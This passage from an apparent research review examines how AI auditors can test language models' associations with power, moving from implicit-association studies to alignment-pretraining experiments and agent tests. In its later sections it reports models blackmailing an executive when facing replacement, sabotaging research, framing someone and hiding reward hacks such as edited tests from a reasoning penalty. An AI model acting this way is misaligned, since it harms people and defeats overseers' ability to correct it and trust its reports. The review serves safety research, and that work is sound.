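No published study appears to have isolated a direction for social power or authority as such. The closest candidate is a direction for the authority of a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added notes such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, where X was wrong. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. They then built an authority direction from activations with and without such notes. When they added this direction to the activations for questions without a note, four of five open models switched to the wrong answer in 16.1% to 58.8% of cases.

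Kumar and Chopra also built separate directions for a source and for a user who claims to be an expert, and removed each one. These are the changes in how often Qwen3.5 accepted the wrong answer:

| Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

Deferring to a source and deferring to a user are thus at least partly separate inside this model, and two other models gave similar results. If even these two kinds of deference don't share a direction, a single direction for all social authority seems unlikely. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the authority direction also partly encodes whether an endorsement is present at all. The direction concerns whose claims the model accepts, while an audit of power has to identify whom the model represents as in charge.

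Other candidates sound more relevant than they are. The power-seeking dataset measures a model's tendency to seek power, and the ambition probe detects striving. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found directions for hierarchy, but there "hierarchy" means depth in a branching structure, such as the steps of a proof. Its method is still worth following, because it showed that removing the directions hurt performance on tasks that need the hierarchy, and that the directions carried over to new tasks.

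A direction for social power would have to pass at least these tests:

| Test | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Same words, roles swapped | Different scores for "The captain told the cook to leave" and "The cook told the captain to leave" |
| Grammar | The cook also scores high in "The captain obeyed the cook", where the captain is the subject |
| Characters | Two people in one story get different scores |
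| Kinds of power | A direction for authority ranks the director highest, and one for control ranks the technician with the password highest |
| New settings | A direction built from workplaces also works for families, armies and machines |
| Adding and removing | Other characters obey the cook more or less often, while random pushes have little effect |
| Side effects | Gender, tone and fluency stay about the same |

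Averaged word vectors cannot pass the first test, since both sentences contain the same words. With a language model's activations, the auditor has to choose the right token. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "The cook" at the start of the second sentence cannot reflect what the cook does later. The auditor can instead add the same sentence to both versions, such as "Then the cook closed the door", and record the activations at "cook" there. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a text referred back to a person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers.

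With such a direction, the auditor could return to the control-room stories. They could first put "the AI system" and "the mayor" into the same neutral sentences and compare their scores. A higher score for the AI system would mean that the model represents it as more powerful even when nothing in the text calls for it. The auditor could then remove the direction wherever the model reads or writes "AI system" and generate the stories again. If the share of cities under AI command fell well below 50%, while removing random directions left it unchanged, the representation would be one cause of the association.

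## Checking associations against a model's decisions

A model whose stories put AI systems in command of cities might still advise a real council to leave the final say with the mayor. An auditor can check by giving the model such decisions, but can't test every decision users might hand over to it. An association test is therefore most useful if its score predicts what the model will decide in untested cases.

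Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts the behaviour it should indicate. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, between scores and behaviour. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, so if r is 0.3, the scores account for 9%. At that r, if the data are bell-shaped, someone in the upper half of the scores has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half for the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

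### The dispute over the human test

Psychologists have argued for more than 20 years about whether the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task that inspired the word-list tests for models, predicts what people do. The best-known evidence that it does is *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis that combined results from 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.274 between test scores and behaviour. People's own statements about their attitudes predicted behaviour better on average, at 0.361, but worse than the test on race, where people have more reason to hide their views.

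In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues then reported a lower figure for race and concluded that the test is a poor predictor of who will discriminate. The table shows the main estimates.

| Analysis | Behaviour | r for the test | r for people's own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | All topics | 0.274 | 0.361 |
| 2009 | Black–White race | 0.236 | 0.117 |
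| 2013 | Black–White race | 0.148 | – |
| 2013 data under nearly the 2009 rules | Black–White race | 0.204 | – |

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, calculated the last row and traced most of the disagreement to the choice of correlations. Oswald and colleagues had counted any behaviour that could arguably involve discrimination, including 33 correlations with how people treated or judged White people only, which averaged −0.02. Greenwald and colleagues accepted that both ways of choosing correlations are defensible, but argued that even small correlations matter when they affect many people, or the same person many times. Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test predicts poorly however the correlations are counted.

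Later evidence on effect size favours the critics. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found an average correlation of only 0.079 across 250 outcomes, explaining 0.6% of the variation, although the test reliably predicted 59.6% of those outcomes. So the relationship is probably real but too weak to predict much about an individual.

A correlation also can't show that the association causes the behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change people's scores on such measures. It found that the procedures could shift scores, usually by a small amount, but hardly changed behaviour, and that the changes in scores did not account for changes in behaviour. Only a small percentage of the studies measured behaviour, according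 to the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines Link Between Unconscious Bias and Its Effect on Behavior*, so the findings about behaviour rest on far fewer than 492 studies.

In the 2013 analysis, tests of attitudes, which measure whether people link a group with good or bad, had an average r of 0.16. Tests of stereotypes, which measure whether people link a group with a particular trait, had an average r of 0.03, with an uncertainty range of about −0.08 to 0.14. This difference matters particularly for an audit of power because a link between women and powerlessness is a stereotype in this sense.

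### Choosing a leader and a supporter

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported in 2021 that bias scores calculated from embeddings do not correlate with bias in the language applications that use them. Bai and colleagues therefore tested whether their word-list scores correlate better with a model's decisions.

The researchers wrote a decision task for each of their 21 stereotypes. In the power task, the model first writes short profiles of two employees, such as Steve and Dianne, who will work on a project together. It then recommends one as "leader", "head", "captain" or "chief" and the other as "supporter", "advocate", "backer" or "ally". A decision scores 1 if the man leads, as in the stereotype, and 0 if the woman leads, so an unbiased model would average 50%.

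Across the eight models in the main run, 62.8% of the power decisions followed the stereotype. But the figure depended heavily on the scenario and the wording:

| Version of the power decision | GPT-4 | All models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Main run | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| First variation | 52.0% | 63.9% |
| Second variation | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| Synonyms | 70.0% | 71.7% |

In the second variation, GPT-4 reversed the stereotype about three times out of four. An auditor could not predict both the 70% and 26% rates from any one association score, so testing a single decision reveals little about the others.

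To relate associations to decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt and collected 617 pairs of results across the stereotypes. Their model of the results was:

log odds of a stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

Each one-unit increase in the score multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or about 2.7. The predicted probability rises by a smaller factor, from 61% at a score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. Adding the score improved the fit by 9.7% over a model that ignored it, compared with 1.5% for the embedding measure. This is good evidence that the two tasks are related within that prompt and that word lists predicted decisions better than embeddings did, though most of the variation in decisions remained unexplained.

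However, the decisions closely resembled the word lists, and Bai and colleagues say they tailored the decisions to the associations. In the career test, the model might pair "wedding" with Julia and "management" with Ben, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management, so the second task nearly repeats the first.

When both tasks are in one prompt, the first answer can also influence the second. In one of the printed power decisions, GPT-4 recommends Jason as head because of his "confidence and dominance" and Sandra as supporter because of her "submissive and obedient qualities". The decision prompt for power contains none of these words, but the word list includes "confident", "dominant" and "submissive". The listed words probably carried over into the profiles GPT-4 wrote. If so, the model may simply have stayed consistent with its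 earlier answer.

The main run allows a rough check because it kept the two tasks separate. Across the 21 stereotypes, GPT-4's average association scores and average decisions correlate at about −0.10 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.35). Leaving out the suspicious score of −1 for Arab and Muslim names brings the correlation to 0.01. The largest mismatches are for the four ethnic groups, whose association scores were at or below zero even though GPT-4 recommended the lower-status job for them in 72% to 84% of cases.

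This doesn't refute the result from the combined prompt. The word lists used ethnic names, while the job decisions in the main run described people by their accents, and each scenario has its own baseline. With only 21 stereotypes, a modest positive relationship could also go undetected. Still, the published evidence for a relationship within GPT-4 depends on asking both questions in the same prompt.

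### One candidate or two

The kind of decision also matters. The bias shrank when Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge one person at a time with a yes or no. It approved of female students taking science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. When it instead had to assign science to one person and humanities to another, it could not approve both for the same subject, so a slight preference was enough to determine the assignment.

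So an association score may predict how a model divides two roles between two people but not how it rates applicants one by one. An auditor should test the kind of decision the real system makes. If a company's software scores each application separately, a test that makes the model choose between Steve and Dianne will probably exaggerate the bias.

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on word associations and on a separate decision task. The models paired positive and negative words with "transgender" and "cisgender", and most of the scores linked "transgender" with the negative words. Each model then acted as a scheduler with one medical appointment to give to either a transgender patient or a cisgender patient. Each of the 100 patient pairs appeared in both orders.

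Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, but the OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. If the negative association had driven these choices, cisgender patients should have got more appointments of every kind. When both patients had equally urgent symptoms, the preferences shrank but did not disappear.

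Hirsch and colleagues don't calculate a correlation between the two tasks, but the pattern suggests that the models relied more on specific links, such as one between transgender people and HIV, than on a general negative association. Similarly, a model that links women with powerlessness might pass a woman over as project leader but still recommend her for a post that involves protecting vulnerable staff. The auditor therefore has to state in advance which decisions they expect the association to affect, and in which direction.

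### Altruistic words and forced choices

The main negative result comes from *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), which tested whether associations with altruism predict altruistic choices across 24 models from nine providers. In the word test, the models sorted 16 positive words, such as "generous", and 16 negative ones, such as "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The score could range from −1 to 1, like Bai and colleagues' score.

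In the behavioural test, the models chose between two options in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one, a friend with $100 could keep all of it or donate all of it. Others involved helping a neighbour move, sharing an insight with a competitor for a promotion, and swimming out to a drowning stranger. The prompts allowed no compromise because, in a pilot with a middle option, every model chose it every time.

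The models picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average. The correlation between these choices and the word scores was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.57. That interval is too wide to support Andric's conclusion that associations do not predict behaviour. It includes zero, but also the 0.274 from the 2009 analysis of people, which defenders of the human test consider a success. Andric acknowledges elsewhere that the study could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.5.

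The word test also left little room for the models' scores to differ. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 out of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.963 and Mistral Nemo 0.956, yet Claude chose the altruistic option 85.4% of the time and Nemo only 47.9%. Their nearly equal scores cannot explain this difference. The high scores are unsurprising because most of the words fit their label by definition.

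An earlier pilot with eight models found a correlation of −0.63, suggesting that models with more altruistic associations behaved more selfishly. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.14, so the pilot was also compatible with no relationship or a slight positive one. The change of sign is a good reason to distrust any correlation from a handful of models.

The choices are also a flawed measure of the model's selfishness, because the prompts told the model it was advising a friend, to discourage evasive answers. Advising someone to keep their own $100 isn't selfish, and a model might do so because it respects what the friend wants. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a missing correlation is not evidence against the human test if researchers did not measure the relevant behaviour properly.

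The models also rated their own altruism on a questionnaire. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their choices, again too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study doesn't show that asking models directly works better either. The models also overrated their altruism, at 77.5% on average compared with 65.6% for their choices.

### Comparing items and comparing models

Bai and colleagues and Andric can both be right because they tested different things. Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's decisions were more stereotyped on items where it showed a stronger association, while Andric tested whether models with stronger associations make different choices on average.

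An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Three models take a word-association test of three links with men, then make decisions related to each link. Each cell gives the association score, followed by the share of decisions that follow the stereotype.

| Link with men | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | 0.2, 50% | 0.4, 60% | 0.6, 50% |
| Controlling money | 0.4, 60% | 0.6, 70% | 0.8, 60% |
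| Operating machines | 0.6, 70% | 0.8, 80% | 1.0, 70% |
| Average | 0.4, 60% | 0.6, 70% | 0.8, 60% |

Within each model, the correlation is 1, and the share of stereotyped decisions rises by 10 percentage points whenever the score rises by 0.2. But across the three models' averages, the correlation is 0. Model C has much stronger associations than Model A but makes stereotyped decisions just as often.

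Post-training could easily produce this pattern. If Model C's developer trained it to treat candidates evenly whenever it makes a decision, all its decision figures would fall while its word scores stayed the same, and the link with machines could still be its worst. The reverse could also happen, where models differ consistently from one another but their individual scores don't predict which decisions will be biased.

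The comparison that matters depends on what the auditor needs to decide. An auditor choosing between three suppliers needs scores that compare models correctly, and the scores in the example would wrongly make Model A look safer than Model C. But if the auditor has already chosen Model C and has time to examine only one kind of decision, comparing scores within that model would correctly point to decisions about machines.

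The dispute about the human test is about differences between people, so its figures are closer in kind to Andric's comparison. The odds ratio of 2.7 from Bai and colleagues can't be compared with an r of 0.274, and it doesn't show that word tests work better for models than for people.

### How many models a comparison needs

The number of models needed to detect a correlation is approximately:

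n = [2.8 / arctanh(r)]² + 3

This assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Arctanh is a standard function that makes the uncertainty of a correlation roughly the same whether the correlation is weak or strong.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 782 |

If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 24 models would detect it only about 30% of the time. Even 85 models may be too few in practice, because related models are not independent. Seven of Andric's 24 models came from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which presumably share much of their training. Running each model more times makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models compared.

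Unreliable measurements weaken the correlation further:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the decisions)

Reliability is how well two measurements of the same thing agree, from 0 to 1. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be only 0.3, and detecting it will require 85 models instead of 29. GPT-4's power decisions varied from 26% to 70% between versions of the main study, which suggests that low reliability is a serious concern.

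### A study of power that would settle the question

No published study seems to have tested whether associations with power predict decisions both within and across models. A study that did so would need the following:

1. **The same models for both tasks.** At least 85 models do the word test and the decisions under the same system prompt and reasoning setting, but in separate conversations. If there are too few suitable models, researchers can train small ones that differ in the association, as Zhao and colleagues did with 120 models and verbal habits such as mentioning goblins.
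2. **Several links with power.** The word test covers perhaps a dozen pairs, such as men and women, managers and engineers, or AI systems and human officials. The researchers drop any list on which nearly every model scores close to 1.
3. **Decisions by other writers.** People who have not seen the word lists write at least ten decisions for each pair. One might ask whether a water company's control software or its shift supervisor should have the final say on closing a valve. Software checks for words shared with the lists, and readers confirm which option gives someone more power.
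4. **Predictions fixed in advance.** Before collecting any data, the researchers publish the direction they expect for each decision and their rules for refusals. They also include decisions that the association should not affect, such as who gets the desk by the window.
5. **A simpler rival.** The researchers also ask each model directly who should have the final say in general. If the answer predicts the decisions as well as the word test does, the word test adds nothing.

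The analysis has to separate the two comparisons. For link i in model m, it can estimate:

decision(i, m) = a + b₁ × [score(i, m) − average score of m] + b₂ × average score of m + error

Here b₁ shows whether a model's stronger associations go with its more biased decisions, and b₂ shows whether models with stronger associations make more biased decisions overall. In the invented table, b₁ is 50 points per unit of score and b₂ is 0. The number of models mainly limits the precision of the b₂ estimate, while the b₁ estimate also becomes more precise with more links.

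To test whether the association causes the decisions, the researchers would also have to change the association. Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally, which lowered its average association score from 0.40 to 0.24, but they don't report what happened to its decisions. It would be easy to repeat the decision test with that instruction, but the instruction could affect the decisions directly rather than through the association. A cleaner test would be to remove the direction that represents the association from a model's activations and compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

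If b₁ is clearly positive and b₂ is close to zero, auditors could use word tests to choose which decisions to examine in a model, but not to rank models by risk. If b₂ is also positive, a quick word test could help screen new models too. If both are close to zero with narrow intervals, and the measurements are reliable, auditors should stop using these tests to forecast decisions and test decisions directly instead.

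## Checking associations against the behaviour of agents

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's files. A model can choose a project leader in a single answer, but an agent makes many choices per task, so a slight tendency has many chances to show. If an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping its authority at each step, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). In practice, the steps are not independent, because the agent reads its own earlier output before it acts again. A remark expressing suspicion of a manager may affect everything that follows, or the agent may correct itself at the next step.

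Agents also face situations that their post-training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. A model can learn from conversations to refuse a request for help with blackmail, but not learn what to do when it finds a compromising email during routine work. It may then fall back on associations from its training text, which includes many stories about machines that resist their makers. GPT-4o drew itself as such a machine in its comics about having its goals changed. It is harder to establish whether these stories affect what a model does.

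### Four diets of text about AI

The most direct way to test how training text affects a model is to change the text and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens of text and varied what the text contained about AI.

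For the filtered version, software removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as the computer HAL 9000. The researchers replaced the removed documents, 9.3% of the main training text, by repeating some of the rest. For two other versions, they kept all the web text and added synthetic documents that imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. These made up about 1% of the total. In one version's documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes choice acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, which researchers call misaligned behaviour, while in the other's they considered similar choices and acted well.

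The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The misaligned option always offered something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Each question appeared in eight formats, which varied the wording and the order of the options.

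Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material on AI safety, and each had thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
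|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered web text | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and Yahia and colleagues found that scores can vary between otherwise identical training runs. Chance may therefore explain part of the six-point rise, but it is much less likely to explain the 36-point fall with the aligned documents.

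A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the two highest figures are hard to interpret. The unfiltered model might firmly prefer the misaligned action on nearly half the questions, or have only weak preferences on most of them. The 9% is much clearer, and it doesn't seem to come from greater skill at answering two-option questions. After post-training, the model trained with the aligned documents scored 55% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 66% for the unfiltered model.

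The filtered model may have improved because it saw fewer AI systems behaving badly, or because it saw less about AI of any kind and so answered more as a person would. Tice and colleagues suggest that good examples matter more than the absence of bad ones, because the aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it rejects it. That is plausible, but it would mean that models trained on these documents learned a way of reasoning about such choices as well as a link between AI and good behaviour.

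### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then repeated the article questions with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with the aligned documents chose it 9% of the time, so the large difference from the initial training persisted.

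Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on the misaligned documents made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt. It still made more than the model trained on the aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. They cite earlier work that supports this idea, but their own experiment doesn't test it.

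The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added misaligned documents only late in the initial training, the increase in misaligned choices did persist through post-training. Aligned documents also worked when added in the last 1% of training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given aligned documents throughout, even though it was trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without training a new one.

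The aligned documents gave some protection, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

This experiment is good evidence that text about AI can cause a model to choose differently, because the researchers changed the text themselves. But none of the models acted as an agent. They were too small to use tools or work through long tasks, and each test was a single choice between two options that the researchers had written. An agent usually has to think of the harmful option itself, and may never do so. It may also choose the right option in a quiz but gradually shift to the wrong one over 40 steps. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured inclinations to take harmful actions, not the ability to carry them out.

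### Why Claude blackmailed

Kutasov and colleagues worked with models that could act. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes turned to blackmail in the kind of scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues also used, where an assistant facing replacement knows about an executive's affair. They considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
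- Training on other tasks, such as programming, had spilled over into it.
- Safety training had a gap, and the model fell back on what its initial training text had taught it to expect of an AI.

They think a gap in safety training is largely responsible. On this view, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story would. This explanation combines two separate claims, that safety training did not cover the situation and that the model drew on fictional AIs instead.

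The researchers first changed the assistant's name in a related test, in which a model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave under other, randomly chosen names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training therefore seems to have attached partly to the Claude character, much as GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI depended on being told that it was ChatGPT. The result supports the idea of a gap, but it can't show that fiction filled it. A model playing "Alex" might behave worse because it was trained on fiction about treacherous machines, or because it has had little training in how a character called Alex should behave.

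In a second experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The researchers then trained the model on a general set of example conversations. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had not been trained on the stories.

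A larger experiment combined fictional stories with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The drop can't all be attributed to the stories, because the documents also described how Claude should behave. In other comparisons, the researchers added about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) to a training set that already had such documents, which cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The AI characters in these stories set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thinking.

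Kutasov and colleagues do not know which of these features is needed, and they accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. Stories about equally calm and ethical people would be a useful control. If those stories reduced blackmail as much, the models would have learned something about good conduct in general, and the link between AI and treachery would matter less.

### Advice that worked without new fiction

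Other training data reduced misbehaviour without changing any stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example answers and averaged the results of three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, answers chosen only for good behaviour | 15% |
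| Similar temptations, answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples in the second row always showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, but they helped only a little. Answers that also explained why the assistant resisted worked far better. The most surprising result came from the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice in an ordinary conversation. These data worked as well as the set of similar temptations that was 28 times as large.

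The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

These results strengthen the claim about a gap in safety training, since several ways of filling the gap worked. A smaller experiment also fits this claim, because the model improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools to some training conversations, even though it never needed the tools.

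The claim about fiction remains much less certain, because a remedy can work without acting on the cause. The advice data would probably have reduced blackmail whether the behaviour came from science fiction, crime novels about human blackmailers or a mistake in post-training. Steering a later Claude model towards "calm" also stopped the blackmail, but that doesn't show that a lack of calm in the training text had caused it.

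Kutasov and colleagues also have only limited evidence against the other two explanations. They point out that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new documents. But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so this is weak evidence about whether training on programming or other skills had done damage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that, in a different family of models, most safety-related properties seem to come from the initial training text and the example answers together, not from reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind cautions against applying this to other models.

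Tice and colleagues both added and removed text about AI, but tested only answers to questions. Kutasov and colleagues tested agents, but they added good examples without removing the bad ones. Together, the two studies make it likely that descriptions of AI influence how models act, and the evidence is stronger for good descriptions. It is a reasonable hypothesis that treacherous machines in fiction caused Claude's blackmail. To test it, researchers would have to remove that fiction from the training text of a model large enough to act as an agent.

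Training against a test also makes the test less useful to an auditor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after its developers trained it on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. An auditor who found no blackmail would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on such scenarios.

### Senior and junior models

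Agents increasingly work with other agents, so how they respond to rank also matters. In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment in which people saw a partner's answer and decided whether to keep their own. Two models each rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each then received information about its partner, along with both ratings, and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

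One model might be a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

| First model | Second model | First defers | Second defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, senior | GPT-4.1 Nano, junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, equal | GPT-4.1 Nano, equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77% | 74% |
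| GPT-4.1 Nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, no rank | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no rank | 76% | 75% |

The seniority labels made a clear difference between identical models, but between different models they worked only when the more capable one was labelled senior. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than rank and that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable.

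The table doesn't support that conclusion well. If the models recognised the difference in capability, GPT-4.1 Nano should have deferred less than GPT-3.5 Turbo when neither had a rank, but they deferred equally often. A simpler explanation for the high rates is that different models disagree more often. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, and a model can't move towards a rating it already shares. Barkett could check this by counting only the reviews on which the two first ratings differed.

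The reversed labels may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with capability. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of cases whatever its label, so it may have ignored rank. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo as senior and junior would show whether it did, but the experiment has no such pair.

The wording of the labels limits what even the clear result can show. In a pilot, Barkett described only the models' credentials and expertise, and the gap in deference was 6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap of 35 points appeared after the prompts stated whose judgment should take precedence, so a junior model that defers may just be following an instruction. A test for an unprompted association with rank should mention a job title without saying how much weight it deserves. Both models are also small or old, and a film review gives neither of them anything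 to control.

### Pronouns and obedience

Conversations between characters of unequal rank let researchers compare how models write about rank with how they respond to it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a police captain and a lieutenant. People who read the character descriptions saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

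Earlier research on people found that leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than those they lead. Vijjini and colleagues counted these words in conversations where the characters worked on a shared task. In separate conversations, one character tried to change the other's mind or made an unsafe request, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. Human annotators agreed with its judgments in about 80% of cases.

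The first column of figures shows how much more often the senior character said "we" than the junior one did, as a share of all words. The other columns show how much more often the senior character persuaded the junior one, or got it to comply, than the reverse. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | "We" | Persuasion | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
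| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.04 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Qwen's characters used pronouns in the same way whatever their rank, but its junior characters complied with unsafe requests more readily than its senior ones, by one of the largest margins of the six models. An auditor who looked only at pronouns would have missed this. Across the models, the difference between ranks in the use of "we" has a correlation of 0.33 with the difference in compliance and −0.54 with the difference in persuasion. With only six models, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.66 to 0.90 and −0.94 to 0.48, so differences in pronouns could predict differences in compliance well, not at all or in the wrong direction.

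The measurements of obedience are not very stable either. Qwen's compliance gap is 3.4 points in the main results but 1.8 in a later comparison of model sizes. The absolute rates are also low. GPT-5's junior characters complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests and its senior characters with 5.2%, and some requests were mild, such as telling a dirty joke.

An association can remain in a model's language after an instruction has almost eliminated the related behaviour. When the researchers described harmful compliance to GPT-5 and told it to show none, its characters complied with at most 0.3% of unsafe requests, whoever made them. When they described the pronoun pattern and told GPT-5 to avoid it, the senior character still said "we" more often, by 0.69 points. Pronouns are probably harder to control because they occur in almost every sentence, while a refusal takes one decision. These were scripted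 conversations between characters, with no tools or consequences, so an agent given a dangerous order by a real manager may respond differently.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Conversely, a model's text can improve while its conduct gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example when an agent changes the tests its program has to pass.

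Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to such hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

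The percentages are easier to understand as counts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the total grew by 26%, in line with the suspicious features in its solutions:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent shortcuts | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only 10%. Related words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model described its shortcuts more briefly or in milder terms. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more.

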